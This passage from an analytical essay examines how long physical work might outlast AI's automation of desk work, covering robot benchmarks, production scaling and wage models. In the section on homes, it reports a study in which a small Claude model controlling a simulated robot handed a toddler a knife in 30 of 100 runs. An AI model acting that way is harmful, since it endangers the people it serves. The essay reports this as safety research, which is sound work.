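| Erdil | All remote work | About 2045 | Start, strictly defined |
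| Grace and colleagues | Every task, or every occupation | 2047, or 2116 | End, strictly defined |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | From 60% to 90% of all paid tasks | 15 years | Roughly the whole interval |
| Davidson | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 3 years | Desk work only |
| InvestmentNews, economists | Participation in 2050 | 55.0–59.2% | Neither end |

All of these forecasts except the economists' concern what machines can do, and none gives a date when machines will be doing most paid work. A few forecasters have directly estimated how long physical work would take to follow, and their answers depend heavily on how fast factories could build robots.

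### Whether organisations set the pace

The main argument for a long wait between capability and use is that organisations change slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and deciding to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

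For example, a company may develop a model that can interpret contracts. Someone then has to build a product that can search a law firm's files without revealing one client's secrets to another. The firm still has to decide who checks the results, find an insurer, and change how it charges clients if it bills by the hour. A better model could shorten some of these steps, but the partners would still have to agree on new prices.

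Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep this view while expecting AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulations and different regulation could make trials faster.

They also doubt that AI is as close to mastering professional work as many tests suggest. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If they are right, the interval is further from starting than AI's success in mathematics might suggest.

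The best reply is that old organisations don't all have to change. A new accounting firm could use AI for nearly everything from its first day and take clients from firms that still employ hundreds of people. AI could also do much of the reorganising, such as moving records into new software. Bengio agrees that companies need years to build AI into their work but says they are "eager to do it". The software company that asked its engineers to double their output managed it in about a year, and soon had AI reviewing most of the code. But its managers wanted the change and could order it, which is harder in a hospital or a court.

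Narayanan accepts that a sudden break with the past could make his framework fail, for example if AI began to improve itself. He argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

If organisations do set the pace, the automation interval could be longer or shorter than the capability interval. Robots cost money, take up space and need safety checks, so firms may adopt them more slowly than software, which would lengthen the interval. But most cleaners and warehouse workers lack the licensing laws and liability rules that protect professionals, which would shorten it. The slowness of organisations is therefore much better evidence that broad automation will come late than that it will come long after the professions are automated.

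### The case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued for a late start by asking when the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would match the earnings of everyone who could work remotely. He estimates those earnings at about $20 trillion a year worldwide. He scaled this up from about $7.4 trillion in the United States, allowing for the smaller share of remote work in most other countries.

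If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average percentage rate, this would take seven or eight years from April 2025. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's revenue had also been rising by a roughly constant amount each quarter since early 2023, not by a constant percentage. At that pace, this would take centuries, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic, so he settled on about 20 years.

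Erdil's other estimate compares computers with brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains by 2045. He thinks AI will need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at multi-step research. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that human brains do well.

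The strongest reply to the revenue argument is that revenue growth hasn't slowed yet. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in autumn 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If it kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion a year in about 2032. Another year of fast growth doesn't rule out a later slowdown, but Erdil's forecast depends on that slowdown happening.

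The $20 trillion threshold may also be too high. It assumes that employers will pay about as much for AI as they now pay people. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, $2 trillion would be enough, and Nvidia's revenue would need to double only about two more times.

Another objection is that AI could improve its own software so quickly that it no longer needed much more hardware. Erdil doubts this because researchers also need real-world data and computing power for experiments, but he calls his arguments "not very strong". He gives a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for several months while the supply of computing power no more than doubles.

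Even if Erdil is right about a late start, the interval could be short. He expects growth to accelerate sharply once AI has automated much of the economy, because people can then invest the extra output in more chips, factories and research. Someone could therefore accept 2045 as the date for automating remote work and still expect machines to take over most physical work within a few years of that date.

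## Whether physical work would follow soon

If AI took over most professional work in 2035, plumbers and nurses might keep their jobs for another three years or fifty. How long they keep them depends on whether the progress that automates professional work goes on to automate the rest (premise 4). It also matters whether forecasters can estimate how long that would take (premise 5).

Well-informed people disagree widely about how soon AI could take over physical work. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI could run mines, power stations and chip factories without any human labour. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives a median estimate of 50 years. They disagree mainly about when robots will be good enough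 and what it would take to build and maintain enough of them.

### The case for a short interval

The blog Second Thoughts sketches an argument that capable robots would follow soon after AI can do most desk work. Robot software is already improving quickly, using the same methods that worked for language models. Such AI would speed this up, and might improve the hardware too. Once general-purpose robots seemed within reach, investors would spend heavily to finish them. The blog's author calls this argument "handwaving".

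A fuller version of the argument starts with the physical work that people already do through a computer. A pilot can fly a drone from another continent, and an operator can move a crane from an office. An AI that could do everything people do at a computer could operate these machines too, and it could lay bricks if somebody built a suitable machine. Many copies of the AI could work on designing that machine. Once one robot had learned the trade, its maker could copy the software to a million others, whereas every human apprentice has to learn from the beginning.

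The argument depends on what counts as desk work. If desk work includes flying drones, then AI that can do all of it can operate some machines by definition. But AI could take over law, accounting and most engineering without being able to fly anything. Premise 4 holds only if this more limited AI would also lead to good robots, which we have to check by experiment.

### Language models as robot operators

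Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, doubted that language models would help much. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," Brooks said in an article by Samuel Greengard, quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*

Early results partly supported him. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on controlling several simulated robots and a real four-legged one. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. None of them got a collapsed humanoid robot back on its feet, and the best completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models were also far too slow to keep a legged robot balanced, which takes about 83 commands a second. They could give only one every few seconds, so Berman and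 colleagues paused the simulation while each model generated its next command.

The language models did much better when they only gave instructions to a separate network, already trained on robot movements, that controlled the joints. With the robot arm, this combination usually did worse than the network alone, but the strongest models helped with tasks that the network couldn't do by itself.

That was in July 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model could practise a task five times, keeping the notes and code it wrote, and then had ten attempts at the task in rooms it hadn't seen. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

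GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. The hardest tasks were loading a dishwasher and loading a washing machine. Across all the models, 90 attempts put only five dishes in the rack, and no model got all the laundry into the drum. A small child would find an abacus harder than laundry, but abacus beads are rigid and slide along fixed rods, while a wet shirt can take any shape.

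An October test showed a similar split. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse at complicated handling, such as opening doors and pouring.

General models have since taken the overall lead in one ranking. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into an index, and language models held its top two places in November. Playground measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores an older one on the same test. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

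A model can beat an older system more often and still not be useful. In one test with real robots, the leading language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for the same half-hour, and would presumably need only a minute or two for most household chores. Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September holds for another year, the best model will complete nine in ten of these tasks for about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it will complete about a quarter. The faster projection relies on only three months of data, and Playground benefits from interest in the subject because it sells evaluations of robot software.

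In Playground's data on 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81), as premise 4 would lead us to expect. However, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground suspects that their developers trained them specially for robots, but can't confirm it. If so, robots won't improve simply as a side effect of better programming and legal research, and companies will have to work on them separately, which they seem willing to do.

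### Touch and hands

Brooks's best-known objection concerns touch. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, summarises it as the claim that we don't have sensors that could record what a human hand feels. If so, nobody could collect the right kind of touch data. Lee, who shares some of this worry, points out that dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

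A test by the roboticist Benjie Holson counts against the strongest version of this objection. Holson invented tasks that he thought were beyond current robots, including putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both without force sensing. Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. A person controlled the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and the company then trained a model on the recordings.

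Recording people in this way may not be very expensive. Suppose physical work consists of 10,000 basic tasks, each needing 300 recordings of two minutes. That is 100,000 hours, which 500 people could finish in five weeks. The total would be much larger if every kind of tap, valve and pipe needed its own recordings. Robots therefore need to handle variations they haven't seen, and demonstrations of a single task don't show whether they can.

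Robots are still unreliable at fine handling. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google DeepMind's own results for its July 2026 model. A robot with dexterous hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but tied a rubbish bag in only 44% and screwed in a bulb in only 36%. Screwing in a bulb is probably harder than unscrewing one because the robot has to line up the threads first, which people do largely by feel.

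Robots' progress on precision tasks has been uneven. Playground found no measurable improvement between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds within three months. That rise makes it risky to predict that touch will hold robots back for decades, but one sudden improvement doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved.

Robots could also manage without excellent hands if people redesigned the things they handle. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. Builders could likewise use pipes with snap-together fittings, which a robot could easily install and replace. This is much easier to do in a new building than in one from 1920, where a plumber may have to loosen a corroded nut behind a wall without seeing it. Plumbers who repair old houses may therefore keep their work longer than those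 who fit out new ones.

### What 96% success means in a factory

Google DeepMind's newest robot model has done some factory work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it in November as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

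This was a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the production line was moving. Without these figures, we can't tell whether the robots would have saved Mercedes-Benz any money.

A 4% failure rate can be expensive. Suppose the robot picks a bracket every ten seconds and succeeds 96% of the time. It then fails about 14 times an hour, so someone has to stay nearby. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every three hours, and one person could look after dozens of robots. Long tasks are harder still. If a repair takes 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 96% of the time but can't correct mistakes, it completes only 44% of repairs.

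The last improvements in reliability can take many years. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. A robot that sorts brackets doesn't need that much reliability, because a dropped bracket hurts nobody, but a robot nurse would need it because its mistakes could hurt patients.

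Homes are harder than factories for the same reason. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first with written questions and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. But when controlling the robot, they often misunderstood what was around them, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so a real robot wouldn't do this nearly as often. Still, the result shows that an AI can know that toddlers shouldn't have knives and fail to act on this when controlling a robot.

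### Whether faster AI research speeds up robots

The case that physical work would follow soon assumes that AI will accelerate robotics research. AI has probably begun to accelerate research on AI itself. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

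Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which AI learns most easily, and doesn't measure progress in robotics.

Some of the speed-up should still reach robots, because general models can now control them. If Anthropic and OpenAI improve their models faster, the robots those models control will improve faster too. Playground's index fits this explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra produced most of the recent jump, within eight days of each other, while software made only for robots has so far kept improving at the older, slower pace.

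AI can also do part of a robotics researcher's job. Gasgoo reports that Google used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to create simulated training data and work out why robots had failed. But somebody still has to test the results on real machines, which limits how much time AI can save, as experiments do for laboratory scientists.

Wear is hard to test quickly, even though better simulations could shorten other tests and a rich company could run a thousand robots side by side. To find out whether a robot's hand still works after 10,000 hours of use, an engineer has to run it for about 14 months without a break. Running a hundred hands at once gives more reliable results but takes just as long. Engineers can wear out parts sooner with heavier loads, but then they have to guess how the results apply to normal use.

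### Copying what one robot learns

Copying software costs almost nothing, which is an advantage over apprenticeships. If it took ten years and a billion dollars to teach one robot plumbing, the training would cost $1,000 per robot once a million robots used the same software.

Copying learned skills between robots works best if the robots are identical. In July, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it was still very difficult to move learned skills from one robot body to another. A five-fingered hand can't simply repeat the movements of a two-fingered gripper. The difficulty may not last, since The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2 could adapt to a new machine within a few hours. A large manufacturer could also avoid most of the problem by building millions of robots to one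 design.

Workplaces would still differ, and a robot copied from one factory would lack the knowledge specific to another. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's semiconductor factories if everyone in the industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

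Cotra gives two answers. The first is that companies have a good reason to train AI on such knowledge, because chips are scarce and automating the work would be very profitable. The second is that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, as a new employee does. The first answer works better for chip factories than for a small town's water pipes, where learning the local details would earn less. The second depends on AI learning from a few attempts, which people still do much better than robots.

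### How long it takes to build enough robots

Even perfect software would need robots to do physical work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months since 2022.

If factories make R robots in the first year and output grows by a factor of g each year, the total after n years is

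R × (gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

Producing 100 million robots in total would take a little over 12 years if output started at 20,000 and doubled every year, or between eight and nine years if it tripled every year. The table compares these figures with actual output in 2025.

| Yearly growth in output | Years to 100 million, starting from 20,000 | Years to 100 million, starting from 16,000 | Years to 1 billion, starting from 16,000 |
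|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 12.3 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Tripling | 8.4 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| Quadrupling, as in 2022–2025 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.8 |

Starting with 16,000 robots instead of 20,000 delays the estimated date by only a few months, while the growth rate can change it by more than five years. If output kept quadrupling every year, factories would have made 100 million humanoids by early 2032.

Denain and Rivière warn against relying on that trend. Quadrupling output is much easier from a few thousand robots than from a few million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Demand from those buyers will run out long before they have bought 100 million. Output could keep growing that fast only if robots became useful enough for ordinary employers to order and cheaper than the people they would replace.

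A hundred million robots also wouldn't automate most physical work. Billions of people do such work, so there would be at most one robot for every twenty of them. A robot could work 140 hours a week instead of 40, but if it worked at a third of a person's speed, it would do only slightly more in a week than one person does. A billion robots is therefore a more realistic target for broad automation worldwide, unless simpler machines take over much of the work.

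Denain and Rivière also looked at what could slow production. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no constraint, and usually more than two years in the West. Most parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers for its load-bearing joints, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, if humanoid makers buy them all. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

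Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. In their view, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expanded aggressively, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

We can extend this scenario by assuming that output doubles every year after 2031. If factories made 1.5 million humanoids in 2031, the total would reach 100 million in early 2037, or in mid-2034 if they made 10 million. That is about six and a half to nine years after robots became good enough, and reaching a billion would take around ten to twelve years. Denain and Rivière left out robots helping to build more robots, which could shorten these times after the first few million.

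The count so far includes every robot ever made, even broken ones. Short working lives matter little while output is growing fast, because most robots are new. If output doubles every year and each robot lasts three years, seven-eighths of all robots are still working, and reaching 100 million working robots takes only about ten weeks longer. Working life matters much more once growth stops. Factories would then have to make 33 million robots a year to keep 100 million working if each lasted three years, compared with 10 million a year if each lasted a decade.

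Frequent repairs could be a bigger problem. Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Maintaining 100 million robots would take 20 million technicians if each robot needed a day of a technician's time every week, but only about 430,000 if each needed a day a year. Robots could eventually repair each other, but repair is among the tasks they do worst, because each fault is different and often in an awkward place.

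### Driverless taxis as a test

Driverless taxis are the best recent example of how long a working robot takes to spread. Waymo opened its fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Six years later, its taxis operate in more than ten American cities and have driven hundreds of millions of kilometres. That total is less than 0.02% of the roughly 5 trillion kilometres Americans drive each year.

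Suppose driverless cars now covered 500 million kilometres a year and doubled that every year. They would need about 12 more years to do half of all American driving. They would reach that point roughly 18 years after the first public service and almost 30 years after Google started its driverless car project in 2009.

Other robots could spread faster than driverless taxis, which share the road with people who never agreed to be near them. One fatal crash can stop a whole taxi service, and Waymo has to map each new city and adapt its software before carrying passengers there. A warehouse owner can buy robots and keep other people away from them.

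But Waymo had advantages that humanoid makers lack. It could buy finished cars from an industry that makes tens of millions a year, and ordinary mechanics could already repair most of their parts. It also had to automate only one task, driving. A company selling robot plumbers would have to develop the body, the factory and the repair network together.

Lee's other example suggests that danger and regulation aren't the only causes of delay. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects people still had to maintain the robots and that delivering lunches didn't earn enough to pay for rapid growth. A robot that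 replaced an electrician would earn far more per hour than one that replaced a lunch courier, so its maker could afford to expand faster.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee forecast what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could keep its power stations running, mine materials, and make more chips and robots even if every human died. This is a stricter condition than broad automation in one way, because a single indispensable human job would prevent it, but easier to meet in another, because AI doesn't need nurses, restaurants or hairdressers. Their forecasts also start from the time of the debate, not from the automation of professional work, so neither gives the time between that and broad automation.

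They disagree mainly about why today's humanoids are nearly useless. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software. Factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so a sufficiently good AI would have bodies to operate from the start, and production would grow from there. Lee thinks the bodies themselves are inadequate. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while humanoids, in his view, still need better hands, batteries that last, parts that don't wear out and affordable repairs.

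The results from 2026 favour Cotra on the software. Better models made the same kinds of robot perform much better within months, which wouldn't have happened if the robots' bodies had been the only limit. The results provide almost no evidence on durability, because none of the tests described here measured how many months a robot could work before it broke down.

Lee also expects simpler machines to remain cheaper than humanoids for most tasks. A robot arm bolted to the floor might do 99% of a job, while a person does the remaining 1%, such as carrying parts over to it. Somebody would still have to be at a particular mine in Chile or climb a particular telephone pole. He therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will eventually take over these remaining tasks too. Cotra compares this to language models, which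 learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of text.

Lee and Cotra disagree less about manufacturing than their headline forecasts suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion cost-effective robots. This overlaps with the extended Epoch AI scenario, in which reaching a billion robots takes 10 to 12 years. Lee's 50-year forecast therefore implies a wait of 30 to 40 years for a good enough prototype, whereas Cotra thinks a good enough body may already exist.

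Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which AI far more intelligent than people invents tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. There is little evidence either way, since nobody has built such an AI or such a machine.

Lee comes close to forecasting the interval directly. He expects that AI could one day make all of a society's important decisions while people with cameras and earpieces did the physical work under its direction. He thinks this would be possible "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. A plumber would then have at least ten more years of work after AI could replace engineers and managers, although the plumber might be taking instructions from an AI. Many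 physical jobs would disappear earlier, because Lee's interval ends when robots can do everything people do, and broad automation requires them to do only most of it.

Cotra says she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, and wants to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make. Lee says he would expect a shorter wait if humanoids became cheap, repairable and numerous, even with poor hands. Robot software clearly hasn't stagnated. Humanoid output has grown quickly too, but mostly for customers who don't need the robots to do a day's work, so this growth isn't yet the sign Lee is looking for.

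Past forecasts are a reason to distrust any confident date. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive and found that robotics is "always about a decade away". In 1983, a Wall Street analyst expected a real market for personal robots in ten years. In 2005, a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Cotra's ten-year estimate fits this pattern, though robots are much better now than they were in 1983.

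Premise 5 is therefore more believable for the part of the interval spent manufacturing robots than for the part spent making them reliable. Once employers want a particular robot and it works reliably, forecasters can count factories and gears and estimate to within a few years how long it would take to build 100 million robots. They can't yet estimate as precisely when a robot will be able to work in strangers' houses for years without constant repairs.

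## Work and wages during the interval

Suppose AI has taken over most of the work of lawyers, accountants and engineers, while plumbers, cooks and nurses still work much as they do now. Legal advice, software and building plans would be almost free, but there would be no more people to lay pipes or change dressings than there are now. Many former professionals would need other jobs, and some would try to become electricians.

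Manual workers' wages during the interval affect how long it lasts. If wages rise, employers save more by replacing workers with robots, and investors have more reason to fund them. If former professionals crowd into manual jobs and push wages down, both incentives weaken.

### How much free desk work could raise output

Epoch AI estimated how much the US economy would grow if AI automated all remote work but no other work. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the tasks in the O\*NET database and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work, or how easily one can replace the other.

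In the essay's cautious case, this elasticity is 0.5. Let R be the amount of remote work and N the amount of other work, both equal to 1 today. Then

output = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

If AI makes remote work practically unlimited, 0.34/R shrinks to almost zero and output approaches N ÷ 0.66. If nobody changed jobs, N would stay at 1 and output could rise to at most 1.5 times its present level. Epoch AI assumes that half the displaced workers move to other work. Of every 100 workers, 34 lose their remote work and 17 of them join the 66 doing other work, so N rises to 83/66, or about 1.26. Output can then rise to at most 1.26 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.9 times its present level. Even if all 34 moved, the limit would be only about 2.3 times the present level.

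Automating cognitive work can raise output only so far, because cognitive and physical work depend on each other. AI could draw a million house plans overnight, but bricklayers would still have to build the houses.

An elasticity above one removes the ceiling. At an elasticity of 2, for example, the formula becomes

output = (0.34 × √R + 0.66 × √N)²

and output keeps growing as long as R does, even if N stays the same. In practice, people would have to keep replacing things that need physical work with things that don't, such as a clinic visit with a video call or a restaurant meal with a film. The table shows output as a multiple of today's for several elasticities, again with half the displaced workers moving.

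| Elasticity | 10 times as much remote work | 100 times as much | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 53 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.6 | None |
| 2 | 3.3 | 17 | None |
| 4 | 3.8 | 26 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.9, output still has a ceiling, but it is too high to matter much. The essay's author considers an elasticity of 10 more realistic than 0.5 and thinks output would probably grow tenfold.

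People whose work can't be done remotely, such as plumbers, gain whether remote work substitutes for theirs easily or poorly, as long as machines can't do their jobs. If their pay equals what one more worker adds to output, multiplying remote work by 100 raises that pay to 2.3 times its present level with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and to 3.7 times with an elasticity of 2. Their share of all income rises from 66% to 99% in the first case but falls to 18% in the second.

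### What the pandemic shows about replacing physical work

Epoch AI's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from 2020, when roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work. Output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that drop may have been due to millions of people stopping work altogether. The author argues that the switch would have reduced output far more if remote and on-site work were poor substitutes. Fitting the formula to the data gives an elasticity of 12.9, though the author advises taking it with "a huge grain of salt".

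The switch to working from home isn't a good test of whether one kind of work can substitute for another. An accountant who works from home still does accountancy, so the economy has as much accountancy and bricklaying as before. The small fall in output shows that many people can do their jobs from home, but not that more accountancy can make up for less bricklaying. When restaurants and theatres closed, people working from home couldn't supply the missing meals and performances.

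Epoch AI mentions a similar explanation, that people could have done much of their work remotely all along, but argues that the effect of AI would still be very large because there would be more remote work to automate. This is true, but the size of the effect changes a lot. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that jobs people can do entirely from home account for about 46% of US wages. Using 46% instead of 34% raises the ceiling in the cautious case from 1.9 to 2.6, still far from tenfold growth. Official figures may also have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

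The essay's other evidence concerns how easily employers can substitute skilled workers for unskilled ones. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024) reviews many estimates of this elasticity and finds an average of 4 after correcting for bias. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (2021), by the same four economists, corrected for the same kinds of bias but found 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States. Evidence this fragile can't show whether the elasticity is above one. Skill is also a poor proxy for remote work, since surgeons are highly skilled but work in person, while data-entry clerks need less training and can work remotely.

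The figure of 0.5 isn't well established either. Epoch AI borrows it from studies of how people choose between food and other goods, which was the most pessimistic comparison the author could think of. The true elasticity may change over time. A hospital can't replace its nurses with software this year, but in twenty years people may have redesigned hospitals to need fewer nurses. If so, physical work would hold back output most in the first years of the interval.

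### Three scenarios for 2030

Epoch AI's estimate does not cover the years in which people lose their jobs and look for new ones. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the first of those years in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They divide American workers into two groups. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. The rest work in other occupations, for example as electricians and cooks. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, and people move between the groups slowly.

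The three scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030, how widely people use it and how much it disrupts employment. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them and don't regard them as predictions. The table compares output and wages with what they would have been without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
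| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates the task | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
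| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of total income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations of AI and ran the answers through the model. The typical results were close to the substantial scenario.

When AI makes cognitive work cheaper, demand for workers in other occupations increases and their wages rise. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives construction as an example. If AI speeds up designs and permits, companies can start more building projects, and they have to compete for construction workers.

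Workers as a whole gain almost nothing in the extreme scenario. The economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI, but workers receive 45% of it instead of 60%. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, while total pay in other occupations rises by about half.

Unemployment rises so much because changing occupations is hard. In the model, an unemployed cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work is only 17% as effective as a search for cognitive work in normal times, and only 4% as effective in the extreme scenario. The published figures imply that for every 100 cognitive jobs lost by 2030, unemployment rises by roughly 60 people and other occupations gain roughly 40.

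Clerks would probably move into manual jobs sooner than engineers or lawyers would. Unemployed sales and office workers take a job outside the cognitive occupations 28% of the time, compared with 10% for managers and professionals.

Cognitive workers can face lower pay or unemployment, depending on how quickly pay adjusts. In the main version, each year pay closes half the remaining gap between its current level and the level at which employers would hire everyone available. The table shows how the extreme scenario changes if pay adjusts faster or slower.

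| Share of the gap that pay closes each year | Cognitive wages | Cognitive employment | Cognitive unemployment | Other wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, immediately | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% | +70.1% |
| Half (main version) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% | +33.6% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% | +21.1% |

If cognitive workers' pay falls sharply and immediately, employers keep nearly all of them. Few people look for manual jobs, so manual workers remain scarce and their pay rises by 70%. If cognitive workers' pay hardly falls, many more of them lose their jobs and some take manual work, so manual pay rises by only 21%.

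### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues exclude rapid progress in robotics, and they stop at 2030 largely for that reason. The 34% rise in other wages therefore assumes that nobody builds machines to do those jobs. This simplification is reasonable for four years, because factories couldn't make enough robots in that time, but it would make little sense over the whole interval.

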